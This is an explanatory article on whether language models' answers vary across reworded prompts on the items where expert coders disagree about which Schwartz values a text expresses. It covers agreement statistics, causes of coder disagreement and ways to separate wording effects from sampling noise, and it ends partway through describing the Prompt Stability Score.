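# Whether Language Models Vary Across Prompt Wordings Where Human Experts Disagree About Values

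## Background on value judgments, coders and prompts

To study what people value, social scientists often interview them and then ask trained readers to mark which values the transcript expresses. In an invented example, a mother says, "We put something away every month for my daughter's school, before we pay for anything else. My parents couldn't do that for me. If she does well there, she won't have to live the way we did." Three readers could reasonably mark three different values here. One marks security because the mother is guarding her family against hardship, another marks achievement because she hopes her daughter will do well, and a third marks benevolence because she is putting her child first.

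Researchers call such readers coders, and an expert coder is one with training in the subject. Suppose someone gives the same passage to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and asks for the main value. The model outputs "security". When the person rewords the request without changing its meaning, the model outputs "benevolence". The value assigned to the passage therefore varies both from one expert to the next (the expert spread) and from one wording to the next (the prompt spread).

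*Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of interviews to examine directly whether a model's answers change across prompt wordings on the items that divide experts and hold steady where experts agree. If so, a team that can afford only one coder could reword prompts, which costs very little, to find the passages that need a second coder.

An item here is the single thing being judged, which can be smaller than a text. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, asked 1,079 people to rate the values in social media posts. One post said that not every disability is visible. Everyone who rated it found strong concern for other people in it and agreed that it did not express tradition. They disagreed about humility. Some took the post as a reminder to be humble about what one can tell from looking at a stranger, and others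 saw little humility in it. Because raters can agree about one value in a post and disagree about another, the item in work like this is one value in one text.

### Reading values and giving verdicts

The phrase "value judgment" can mean either identifying the values a text expresses or giving one's own moral verdict. For example, a passage might describe a mother who refuses her brother a loan so that she can keep up the school payments. A coder whose moral verdict is that she behaved badly can still mark the passage as expressing security.

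In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) made this distinction explicit. They asked models which value a short text expressed, not which values the models preferred or whether the conduct in the text was acceptable. They also argued that recognition has to come first, because a claim about the values a model endorses in a situation has little support if the model cannot tell which value is at stake.

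Disagreement means something different when people code values in a text than when they give verdicts on right and wrong. Coders share a text and a set of definitions, so when they differ, each can point to a line in the transcript and argue from it. Two people giving verdicts may agree on every fact and every value involved, yet weigh family loyalty against a child's schooling differently. It is also much less clear who counts as an expert in right and wrong than in coding values, where an expert is fairly clearly someone who knows the theory and has practised applying it. A result about one job is therefore weak evidence about the other until someone tests both.

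### The Schwartz theory of values

Security, achievement and benevolence are labels from a theory by Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), Schwartz treated values as goals that people hold across situations and rank by importance, and he distinguished each value by the motive behind it. He derived ten broad values from three needs that every society has to meet: physical needs, coordination between people, and the group's survival. The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so the last row is next to the first.

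| Value | Central goal | Some narrower values under it |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Safety and stability for self, family and society | family security, social order |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | wealth, authority |
| Achievement | Personal success that meets society's standards | ambitious, successful |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | pleasure, enjoying life |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | daring, a varied life |
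| Self-direction | Independence in thought and action | freedom, creativity |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | equality, protecting the environment |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | helpful, responsible |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms | politeness, obedient |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | devout, humble |

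The narrower values began as survey items. Schwartz's 1994 survey had 56, and he explains in *Basic Human Values* that a later revision dropped one and added two. The Common Cause Foundation (2023), a British non-profit, redrew a map from his work that has 58 values, the original 56 plus privacy and self-indulgence. The experts in the interview study also chose from 58 narrower values, which the researchers then converted to the broad ten.

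That conversion can hide a disagreement or bring one out. Two coders who pick "family security" and "social order" disagree on the narrow list but agree on the broad one. A coder who picks "responsible" for the saving mother and one who picks "family security" may have almost the same thing in mind, but their choices fall under different broad values. The sorting is also imperfect, since "responsible" fell among the benevolence values in 79% of Schwartz's samples and among a neighbouring value's items in another 18%.

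The theory's circular arrangement of values is its most relevant part for disagreement. Neighboring values have similar motives. Power and achievement both concern esteem, while security and power both involve controlling people and resources to avoid uncertainty. Values on opposite sides of the circle conflict. Self-direction and stimulation oppose security, conformity and tradition, and power and achievement oppose universalism and benevolence. Tradition and conformity both put the expectations of others above the self, so they share one wedge, with tradition on the outside.

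*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) describes the circle of values as a continuum that researchers may divide into as many or as few parts as they find useful. The original theory divides it into ten broad values, and a later version divides it into 19. The borders between the ten were already blurred in Schwartz's 1994 data. He collected importance ratings from 25,863 people in 97 samples across 44 countries and mapped which narrower values people rated alike. All ten broad values separated cleanly in only 29% of the samples. In 84%, each value either had its own region or shared one with a neighbour, so the overlap was mostly between adjacent values.

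The circle appears not only in people's ratings of their own values but also in scores of the values they express in words. *Value Faces* (2026), a study of how people present themselves in different relationships, includes scores for the values participants showed in conversation. Scores for neighbouring values correlated at 0.26 on average, and scores for opposite values at −0.17.

Chetvergov and colleagues found a similar pattern in models' errors. They gave 1,000 short Russian texts to 21 models and analysed the 20 that reliably returned usable answers. When a model's first choice differed from the reference label, it was a neighbouring value 50.9% of the time, compared with the 24.4% expected from each model's overall tendency to choose particular labels. It was an opposite value 6.4% of the time, compared with an expected 10.8%. Some confusions were mostly in one direction. For example,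 models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism.

The reference labels in that study were ones two other models had agreed on, so they call for some caution. Two people independently labelled all 1,000 texts, and both confirmed the reference label on 611. The eight most consistent confusions also appeared on those 611 texts. But every model saw the same prompt, so the study shows which labels are hard to tell apart, but not whether rewording the prompt changes a model's answers in those cases.

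Coders are therefore more likely to confuse some values than others, but this is only a tendency, and the saving mother is an exception. Achievement and benevolence are not neighbours on the circle. Schwartz uses them as an example of conflict, since pursuing one's own success tends to get in the way of helping others. Both can fit the passage because the success would be the daughter's and the sacrifice is the mother's. Schwartz (2022) notes that any attitude or behaviour typically bears on more than one value, so coders can disagree about a text simply because it contains several motives, even ones far apart on the circle.

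### Codebooks and prompt variants

A codebook is the set of written definitions and rules that coders apply. For the Schwartz values, it would define each of the ten, give examples, and set how many values to mark per interview. It also has to settle awkward cases, such as whether a parent's hope for a child's success counts as achievement, which Schwartz defines as *personal* success. If the codebook has no rule on this, two careful coders can answer differently and both be following it. The codebook is also partly meant to keep coders' own priorities from affecting how they read. Schwartz describes two women looking at the same job offer, one noticing the freedom it would give her and the other what it would do to her social life. Coders could presumably differ in the same way over what they notice in a transcript. Artstein and Poesio, in their survey for computational linguists, *Inter-Coder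 Agreement for CL*, infer that coders who label consistently have come to understand the guidelines alike.

A prompt instructs a model much as a codebook instructs human coders. A prompt variant is one of several versions of the instructions for the same task. "Which of these ten values does the speaker mainly express?" and "From the ten values below, choose the one that comes through most strongly in the speaker's words" are two variants. They are also paraphrases, because they give the same information and ask for the same thing. Adding a line about the speaker's age and job also makes a variant, but not a paraphrase, because it gives the model new information. In *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025) use software to generate rewordings of a prompt, run each one over the same texts, and treat the rewordings much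 as a content analyst treats different coders. They keep the sentence that specifies the answer format the same, so that a change of format is not mistaken for a change of judgment.

The likeness holds only if people and models work from comparable instructions, and often they do not. In the study by Chetvergov and colleagues, the human annotators had a guide with definitions and examples for all ten values, while the models had only the names. Some of the gap between human and model labels in that study may come from the missing definitions.

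A language model's answer can change with the wording of a question even when the meaning stays the same. The model uses the exact words it receives to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text, and its answer comes from those probabilities. No separate step extracts the question's meaning and discards the wording. Training usually makes paraphrases produce similar probabilities, but not identical ones. Suppose one wording gives "security" a probability of 0.46 and "benevolence" 0.44, while a second gives them 0.43 and 0.47. This small shift changes the top answer, but it would not have done so if "security" had started at 0.90. The sensitivity of near-ties is the best reason to expect prompt spread to follow expert spread, since a passage that supports two readings might leave a model with two nearly equal answers. The match is not guaranteed, because near-ties can also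 occur when a model has learned the labels poorly, and some models' answers change a lot with details as trivial as punctuation. Many systems also pick their answers partly at random, so the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. This sampling noise has to be measured separately before any variation can be attributed to wording.

### Krippendorff's alpha

The usual summary of how far coders agree is Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff. The obvious measure, the share of texts on which coders give the same label, has a flaw: coders who hardly ever say yes will agree on most texts whether or not they have read them. Alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

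alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

where the expected disagreement is what chance would produce from the same pool of labels. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Coders who disagree systematically can push it below 0.

Suppose two coders read ten texts and answer yes or no to "does this text express security?". They differ on two texts, so the observed disagreement is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2. Together they gave 20 labels, 10 yes and 10 no. The expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from those 20 differ, which is (2 × 10 × 10) ÷ (20 × 19), or about 0.526. Alpha is then 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.526, or about 0.62.

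If security is rare, the coders may still differ on two texts while only 4 of their 20 labels are yes. The chance of drawing a mixed pair then falls to (2 × 4 × 16) ÷ (20 × 19), about 0.337, and alpha drops to about 0.41.

| Yes labels among the 20 | Texts both mark yes | Texts both mark no | Texts they split on | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.526 | 0.62 |
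| 4 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 0.337 | 0.41 |

The coders agree on eight of the ten texts in both rows. In the second row, seven of those eight agreements are on "no", which is likely by chance when nearly every label is a no. Alpha is even lower in Krippendorff's own example, where two observers agree on six of ten items, with 6 ones and 14 zeros among their labels. It comes to 0.095, barely above chance.

Alpha can be calculated for labels from people or from a model. Barrie and colleagues apply it to a model's answers across reworded prompts, and advise researchers to look for the cause when it falls below 0.8, though they don't set a firm cutoff. Disagreement between experts and between prompts can therefore be measured on the same scale, but alpha describes a whole set of texts and doesn't show which ones caused the disagreement. For example, suppose two experts label ten texts, a model labels the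 same texts under two prompts, and each pair produces ten yes labels out of 20. If the experts disagree on the third and seventh texts, and the model's answers differ between prompts on the first and ninth, alpha is 0.62 for both pairs even though the disagreements are on different texts.

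## What disagreement among human coders contains

When two experts mark different values in a passage, the disagreement looks the same in the data whatever its cause. The passage may support both readings, or the codebook may not make clear when a value counts as present. One expert may mark that value more readily than the other in every transcript, or may have missed the line that mattered. A model's answers on the same passage could plausibly vary across prompt wordings in some of these cases but not all, so how closely that variation can track expert disagreement depends partly on what causes the disagreement.

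Coders trained in the subject also disagree often. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked medical experts to read sentences and mark the relation each one expressed between two terms, such as a drug and a disease. The experts agreed on only 30% of the sentences.

### Ambiguous texts and vague codebooks

Coders in that work had to decide how antibiotics relate to typhus in a sentence saying that antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War and that DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus. A reader who asks why the shortage led people to target the insects will infer that antibiotics treat typhus, while one who goes only by what the words state will find no clear relation. Coders disagreed about this sentence, but they all agreed about another that called antibiotics the first-line treatment.

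*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two reasons an item can have more than one correct answer. A task is ambiguous if it gives too little information to fix one interpretation, and vague if it does not indicate where to draw the line. In the paper's example of ambiguity, raters must judge whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may read it as a fond name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, a football team, while a Dutch rater may recognise a slur from the Second World War. Knowing who said it, and where, would resolve the ambiguity.

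Extra context does not resolve vagueness. Only a rule in the codebook can settle whether the saving mother's hope for her daughter counts as achievement, however much the coder knows about her. But even an exact rule can fail if it depends on a distinction that people rarely put into words. Aroyo and Welty's coders had separate definitions for "cause" (a sufficient cause) and "side effect" (something a drug may bring on). When they read that kidney patients given a certain contrast agent show signs of a fibrosis, some chose "cause" and others chose "side effect", and most experts could not tell which of the two the sentence expressed.

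Ambiguity and vagueness are the sources of expert disagreement that a model is most likely to share. It receives the same passage and, if the researchers supply it, the same codebook. It also learned from text by people who would have read the passage in different ways. But the model will share the ambiguity only if it finds both readings plausible. If it reads "Cheesehead" as a football nickname under every prompt wording, its answer will stay the same on an item that divides an American coder from a Dutch one. And without the codebook's definitions, a model may set the boundary of a category where no coder would.

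A single coder can also be torn between answers. Suppose ten coders must answer yes or no and split five to five. Five may be sure of yes and five sure of no, or all ten may think both answers reasonable and pick one more or less at random. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that forced single answers cannot distinguish these cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to let coders mark every answer they find reasonable, or add a "maybe" with instructions to use it when both answers seem reasonable.

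This matters for comparisons with models because people and models break ties differently. Across 11 rating tasks and 8 commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a model by how well it matched forced answers could yield one that performed 30% worse than the best choice. On a task about toxic comments, the model that best matched the full sets of reasonable answers ranked second worst on forced answers. A model that changes its answer when the prompt is reworded looks more like the torn coder than like two confident camps. If experts disagree mostly because they fall into such camps, the variation in one model's answers across prompts may be a poor proxy for their disagreement.

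### Strict coders, lenient coders and slips

Some coders apply a label more often than others. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a coder who joined in the third round found stigma in 66.7% of items, while two returning coders found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The new coder's agreement with each of them was barely above chance. The set was small, but a few difficult items probably don't explain a gap that wide.

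Coders also bring different knowledge to a text. In an example from Aroyo and Welty, coders read a sentence about the physician who first identified the relationship between haemophilia and an accompanying joint disease. Medical experts marked haemophilia as the cause of the disease, which is true but not stated in the sentence. Lay coders read more literally and marked no relation. A model that has learned the medical fact could easily make the same mistake as the experts.

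Rewording a prompt can shift a model's threshold for answering yes, even though a single model, unlike a panel, has no strict and lenient members who differ in the same direction on every text. For example, "Does the speaker mention security?" invites more yes answers than "Is security central to what the speaker says?", although the difference between these questions goes beyond paraphrase. Strict and lenient coders agree on texts that express a value blatantly or not at all, but disagree on the mild cases. A model whose threshold moves with the prompt will also change its answers on the mild cases. So the model and the experts could vary on the same items even if none of those items had two readings.

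Human coders' careless mistakes are the disagreements least likely to match a model's variation across prompt wordings. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) reserves the word "error" for differences that come from causes such as lapses of attention, and uses "human label variation" for differences between plausible answers. A coder who misses the one sentence about school fees in a long interview has made an error, and another coder will probably miss something else. There is no reason to expect a model's answers to vary where a particular coder was tired, unless the text is so long or dense that everyone makes mistakes on it.

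Slips are difficult to tell from real variation, and Plank lists this among the open problems. Often the only sign of a slip is that one coder disagrees with the rest, which also happens when a coder has a defensible minority reading.

### One coder's consistency over time

Giving the same coder the same text again, after enough time to forget the first answer, helps to distinguish these sources of disagreement. A strict coder will still be strict, a coder who made a mistake will probably not repeat it, and a coder who was torn between two answers may well choose the other one.

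How consistently people label the same item depends heavily on the task. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports on one specialist who marked the grammar of medieval Latin documents that repeat set phrases. When the same wording came up weeks or months later, the specialist gave the same part of speech 99.3% of the time and attached words to the same place in the sentence every time. *Correction as Annotation* treats these figures as an upper bound because it is easiest to be consistent on set phrases.

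Judgments of taste are less consistent. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled rhetorical contrasts in research papers, using labels that included "annoying", and were shown 80 of the items again without warning. The first person gave the same label to 61 of them (76%) and the second to 67 (84%). The second person also used "annoying" more often in a later batch, applying it to 10.0% of the items from recent papers, compared with 5.6% before.

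*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) is closer to the coding of interviews. One expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment with one of seven story functions, then repeated the work months later. The expert divided the myths in much the same places both times but gave the segments different labels. Both readings went through much the same functions, but the start of each was shifted by a step. Models from three families did not show this shift, and their repeated runs started the functions at the same places. This is a case study with one reader and three texts, but it's a useful warning that people and models may be inconsistent in different ways.

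Practice changes coders as well. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, had 25 people label techniques of social influence, such as pressure or flattery, in dialogues. Each labelled 30 texts, then about 174 others over two weeks, then the original 30 again from scratch. On the second pass, experts marked more techniques per text (2.29, up from 2.06) and non-experts slightly fewer (2.51, down from 2.68). The coders changed many of their answers, but agreement between them (alpha) rose only from 0.319 to 0.327.

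These rates set a minimum for how much experts disagree with each other. If two coders have identical views but each repeats only 80% of their labels on a second pass, they will also disagree with each other on about 20% of the items, because a colleague's reading is then equivalent to a second reading by the same coder. A study in which each expert codes each text once cannot separate this instability from real differences of opinion. The equivalent in a model is sampling noise. Researchers rarely measure the human version, which requires asking experts to code a text twice.

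### What training, discussion and voting remove

Most coding projects try to reduce disagreement before anyone analyses the data, and they often succeed. In *NoSta-D Named Entity Annotation for German* (2014), Benikova, Biemann and Reznicek met with their coders, who were marking names of people, places and organisations, and added rules and examples wherever the guidelines had caused misunderstandings. The first team's agreement averaged 0.63 on kappa, a chance-corrected measure much like alpha. A new team that had only the improved written guidelines reached 0.74 and worked 50% faster. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), coders labelled posts from Myanmar in pairs, and their average agreement, uncorrected for chance, rose from 68.75% to 93% by the fourth round.

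Some of that gain is real improvement. Better guidelines clear up vague instructions, and coders catch mistakes when they compare their labels. But a rule can also force agreement on a text with two reasonable readings. Aroyo and Welty cite a sentence in which Monica Lewinsky has come somewhere to escape the chaos of the capital. The guidelines for one well-known project told coders to treat geographic relations as static, so the label counted as correct placed her in the capital, even though a plain reading places her elsewhere. In their experience, increasingly precise guidelines removed disagreement without improving the labels.

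Discussion does not always settle disagreements between coders. *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021) describes a shared task on hate speech in which coders talked through borderline cases and often still could not agree. The organisers sent disputed tweets to a third coder when they could. This yields a usable label, but a tweet that two of three coders called hateful gets the same label as one that nobody doubted was hateful.

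Majority voting hides disagreement however many coders there are, because a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote become the same entry. Plank points out that such aggregation allows only one answer even where several are plausible. Some researchers go further and drop the items with low agreement, which are the ones that need study here. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed annotation research published at seven leading venues between 2020 and 2025 and found the habit widespread enough to call it a "consensus trap".

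Anyone comparing how much a model's labels vary across prompts with how much experts' labels vary needs each expert's own label, recorded before any discussion. Labels recorded afterward make the experts' spread look smaller, but unevenly, because discussion removes the disputes that one rule or one persuasive colleague could settle and leaves the harder ones. This may help the comparison if the remaining disputes are about ambiguous texts, but it hurts if the group merely deferred to its most senior member.

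### Whether rewording moves people too

In all of these cases the coders' instructions stay fixed, apart from deliberate revisions. Prompt spread comes from changing the instructions, so a fair comparison would reword them for people as well. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) did this in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, writing a base prompt for each of four tasks (rating offensiveness, rating politeness, detecting irony and classifying emotion) and then making neutral and sensitive changes to it. They expected people to ignore the neutral changes, such as a synonym, a "please", different punctuation, a typo or a new order for the answer labels. Sensitive changes, which they expected to matter, included replacing the labels, adding definitions, asking for a confidence score or a justification, and telling the reader to be careful. Some, such as added definitions, go beyond paraphrase.

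Five open models, the largest being Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, answered every combination of prompt and text 100 times. These models are well behind current ones. For the human part, Li and colleagues used about a tenth of the texts from the offensiveness and emotion tasks, with the base prompt and nine variants for each task. Ten people answered each combination. Each person saw only one version of a task's prompt, rated 20 texts and completed two attention checks.

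To measure how far answers moved, Li and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of proportions. If P holds the share of each answer under the base prompt, Q the share under a variant, and M the average of the two, then

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ [H(P) + H(Q)]

where H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, a measure of how evenly the answers spread over the labels. The result is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the two sets share no answers at all. Suppose 8 of 10 people call a text offensive under the base prompt and 5 of 10 do under a variant. The entropies are 0.722 and 1, the entropy of the averaged proportions (65% and 35%) is 0.934, and the divergence is 0.934 − 0.861, or about 0.07.

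Mean divergence from the base prompt was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, but this does not by itself show that people were more easily swayed. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of the true proportions, and the divergence includes that sampling error. If five labels are equally likely for a text and the prompt stays the same, two groups of ten answers will still show an average divergence of about 0.18, compared with about 0.015 for two groups of 100. Aroyo and Welty found that, in their own task, the spread of answers stabilized only at about 15 people per sentence.

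The standard deviations are more informative, at 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models. Divergence that comes largely from chance should be about the same for every variant, and the human divergence roughly is. The models' divergence depended much more on which change Li and colleagues had made. Replacing the answer labels shifted the models' answers most. Neutral changes generally shifted them less than sensitive ones, though reordering the labels was an exception. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was the steadiest of the five models.

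Li and colleagues then pooled all the texts in each task and tested whether each variant shifted people's answers more than chance would. Five of the nine variants did for offensiveness, and three did for emotion.

| Change to the base prompt | Expected effect | Offensiveness | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in a different order | neutral | shift | no clear shift |
| One conjunction swapped | neutral | no clear shift | no clear shift |
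| Typos in the labels | neutral | no clear shift | shift |
| Labels in capitals | neutral | no clear shift | no clear shift |
| Labels of a different intensity | sensitive | shift | not tested |
| More or fewer grades of label | sensitive | shift | not tested |
| Synonyms for the labels | sensitive | not tested | shift |
| Definitions added | sensitive | shift | no clear shift |
| Confidence score requested | sensitive | shift | no clear shift |
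| Justification requested | sensitive | not tested | no clear shift |
| Request to be careful | sensitive | no clear shift | shift |

People shifted on two of the eight neutral tests and six of the ten sensitive ones. That fits the researchers' expectations fairly well, but I would not rely on any single row, or advise anyone planning a codebook to do so.

About one of the 18 tests should be positive by chance. The test also treats every answer as independent, although each person gave 20 answers under a single version of the prompt. A few strict raters who happen to be in the same group can therefore create a difference that looks like an effect of wording. The only plain rewording people saw was the swapped conjunction ("and" for "or" in the offensiveness prompt), which had no clear effect in either task. The experiment shows that people respond to new labels and sometimes to new definitions,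 but it provides little evidence about how they respond to a paraphrase.

The prompt variants that shifted people's answers were largely the ones that shifted models' answers most, except for the request to be careful. Li and colleagues pooled the texts for this test, so the result shows a match between prompts but does not show whether people's and models' answers shifted on the same texts. They also found that people's and models' answers tended to be closer when both had the same version of the prompt, which is a good reason to give a model the experts' own codebook.

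Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) used only paraphrases in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their models graded text, for example deciding whether a chatbot's reply was understandable or whether an answer agreed with a reference. The study covered 12 datasets and five models, each with an original prompt and four rewordings written by another model. Three people compared the prompts in pairs and rated how far they required the same task. The average rating was 76 out of 100, which is high but leaves some room for real differences in meaning.

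As a human baseline, ten experienced freelancers rated 650 examples under the same set of reworded instructions, with at least three people rating each example. Their agreement was 0.80 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, and 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha. When a model received an identical prompt five times, agreement among its answers was 0.89. Across the five wordings, agreement fell to 0.24 according to the paper's text, or 0.40 according to the average in its results table. The paper does not reconcile the two numbers, but both are far below the human ones. In the table, agreement was highest for judging whether an answer followed from the evidence (0.69) and lowest for judging the overall quality of a dialogue (0.26). On scales with more than two points, no score appeared under three or more of the five wordings in 41% of cases.

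The human baseline is harder to interpret than the models' scores because the freelancers differed from one another and also worked from different wordings, and the reported averages do not separate these two sources of difference. If the 0.80 includes both, people did better than the models on a harder test. If it comes from comparing people who had the same wording, it does not measure the effect of rewording.

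Subasic and colleagues support their baseline by citing Benikova, Biemann and Reznicek for a fall in kappa from 0.81 to 0.72 when coders received paraphrased guidelines. But the German study by those three researchers describes a different comparison, in which agreement rose from 0.63 to 0.74 with clearer guidelines and a new team. The evidence that paraphrasing changes people's coding only a little is therefore weaker than it first appears, though nothing in either experiment suggests that it affects people as much as it affects these models.

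Neither experiment shows whether rewording moves people most on the items where they are already unsure. Survey researchers have studied the related question of whether people with weak or mixed opinions are easier to sway. *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects* (Krosnick and Schuman, 1988) compared people who held their attitudes strongly with people who held them weakly, using experiments that varied the wording, form and order of questions. People with weak attitudes were generally no more susceptible to these changes, contrary to what most people in the field assumed. The main exception was that they were more likely to choose a middle option when the question offered one.

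A coder who sees good grounds for both security and achievement in a passage may be easier to sway with a new wording than one who has little interest in the choice. Zaller and Feldman argued in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) that people hold considerations that often conflict, and answer from whichever ones are uppermost at the time. A change of wording can bring different considerations to mind. In their data, people who voiced conflicting considerations gave less stable answers when interviewers asked the same question again later. This supports the claim about coders only indirectly, because the study concerns political opinions rather than the reading of transcripts, and the finding is about repeated questions more than reworded ones.

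## What variation across prompt wordings contains

Suppose a model marks security in the saving mother's passage under one prompt and benevolence under another. The new wording may have caused the change, but the second prompt may also have given the model new information, or the model might have given both answers if someone had run the first prompt twice. Variation across prompts is hard to interpret until researchers know how much of it comes from each cause.

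### Four kinds of change to a prompt

A base prompt for that passage might read, "Which value does the speaker mainly express: security, achievement or benevolence? Answer with one word." The table shows four ways to alter it.

| What changes | Altered prompt |
|---|---|
| Words only | "Name the value that the speaker mainly expresses, choosing from security, achievement or benevolence. Reply with a single word." |
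| Format or label order | "Which value does the speaker mainly express: (1) benevolence, (2) achievement or (3) security? Answer with a number." |
| Information supplied | The base prompt, plus "Achievement means success for oneself, not for one's children." |
| The task | "Which values does the speaker express: security, achievement or benevolence? List all that apply." |

Only the change of words is a strict paraphrase, since a reader who understood both versions would have no reason to answer them differently. The numbered version also keeps the question's meaning, but a model can favour a particular symbol or list position regardless of the passage, and software that expects a word may misread a number. Adding the definition gives any careful reader a reason to drop achievement from the answer. If a model first answers "security" and then answers "security, benevolence" when asked for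 all the values, the two answers are consistent.

Researchers define meaning-preserving changes to a prompt differently. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to reach it. Its changes therefore include typos, stray quotation marks and added personas as well as paraphrases. This test works for exam questions, but a passage with two defensible values has no single correct answer to preserve.

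*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) sets a stricter rule, under which the task, the inserted material, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method must all stay fixed while the wording changes. In Messing's study, four versions of the instructions for a multiple-choice exam accounted for 2.7% of the uncertainty in the average score. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies ran out of space. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%.

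Some kinds of change also affect accuracy more than others. Across six multiple-choice exams, Romanou and colleagues found that the worst paraphrase lowered the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by an average of 0.38 percentage points, while the worst typo or similar change lowered it by 6.49. For OpenAI's GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, the drops were 5.66 and 9.32 points. Pooling all of these changes in one study would make it hard to tell how much paraphrasing matters.

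*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) uses 64 prompts built from six components, such as classification rules and a role for the model, so the prompts differ in the information they supply. Readers of the interview study need to check whether its eight configurations also differ in the information they supply.

### Separating wording from sampling noise

The law of total variance splits the variation in a model's answers to one item into sampling noise, which appears even when the prompt stays the same, and the effect of wording. Score an answer 1 if the model picks security and 0 if it does not, and let p be the probability of a 1 under a given wording. Then

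total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

where the average and the variance run over the wordings. The first term is sampling noise and the second is the prompt effect.

Suppose the probability p that a model picks security is 0.3 under every wording. The wording then has no effect, but the total variance is still 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the standard deviation is about 0.46. Someone who runs eight wordings once each will typically get two or three 1s among the 0s, and may mistake this for sensitivity to wording. The table compares this model with two others that also pick security 30% of the time overall.

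| How often the model picks security | Sampling noise | Prompt effect | Total variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time under every wording | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| 10% under half the wordings, 50% under the rest | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Always under 30% of the wordings, never under the rest | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

Single runs cannot distinguish these models, because the total variance of yes/no answers depends only on the overall share of yes answers. Gini impurity is twice this variance, so it is also the same in every row (0.42).

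Repeated runs solve it. If each wording gets 20 runs, the share of 1s still differs between wordings by luck, but much less than single answers do. The standard deviation of the shares would be about 0.10 for the first model, 0.22 for the second and 0.46 for the third. Subtracting the part that luck explains gives an estimate of the prompt effect:

prompt effect ≈ variance of the shares − average of [share × (1 − share) ÷ (runs per wording − 1)]

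With only a few wordings the estimate is rough, and it can even come out below zero when the true effect is nil.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies the same law to test scores by drawing several answers to each question. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they treat the variation within an item as an upper bound on the prompt effect. That bound was about half the variance in correctness for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

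Many researchers try to avoid sampling noise by lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses an answer. At temperature 0 the model takes the most probable option, but tiny numerical differences between runs can still change the answer when two options are almost equally probable. *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) cites studies in which 8–12% of classifications changed over 30 to 50 runs of the same prompt at temperature 0. Noise grows quickly at higher temperatures. When Subasic and colleagues repeated identical prompts at a temperature of 0.7, agreement fell from 0.89 to 0.39, about the same as the 0.40 they found across five different wordings at a temperature near 0. Had they tested each wording once at 0.7, they could not have separated the effect of rewording from sampling noise.

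As Messing points out, temperature 0 has the drawback of hiding how uncertain the model was. In the earlier example, the model's probability for "security" falls from 0.46 to 0.43 under a new wording, just enough for "benevolence" to overtake it. At temperature 0, the wording therefore seems to decide everything. If the model instead samples in proportion to its probabilities, it picks "security" 46% of the time under one wording and 43% under the other, and nearly all the variation is noise. Because the prompt spread can differ this much for the same passage and model, a comparison with experts should state the temperature.

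How much the noise matters also depends on the goal. In Messing's analysis of a safety test, noise between identical runs was large for individual items but made up less than 0.5% of the uncertainty in the overall average, because it mostly cancelled out. A team can largely ignore this noise when measuring what share of interviews express security, but not when looking for the particular passages where a model wavers.

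### The Prompt Stability Score

Barrie and colleagues built their Prompt Stability Score to check both sources of variation before a researcher relies on a model's labels. It starts with a two-part prompt, made up of a task description and a line that fixes the answer format. The first test measures sampling noise by running this prompt 30 times over the same texts (up to 500) and calculating Krippendorff's alpha as if each run were a coder.

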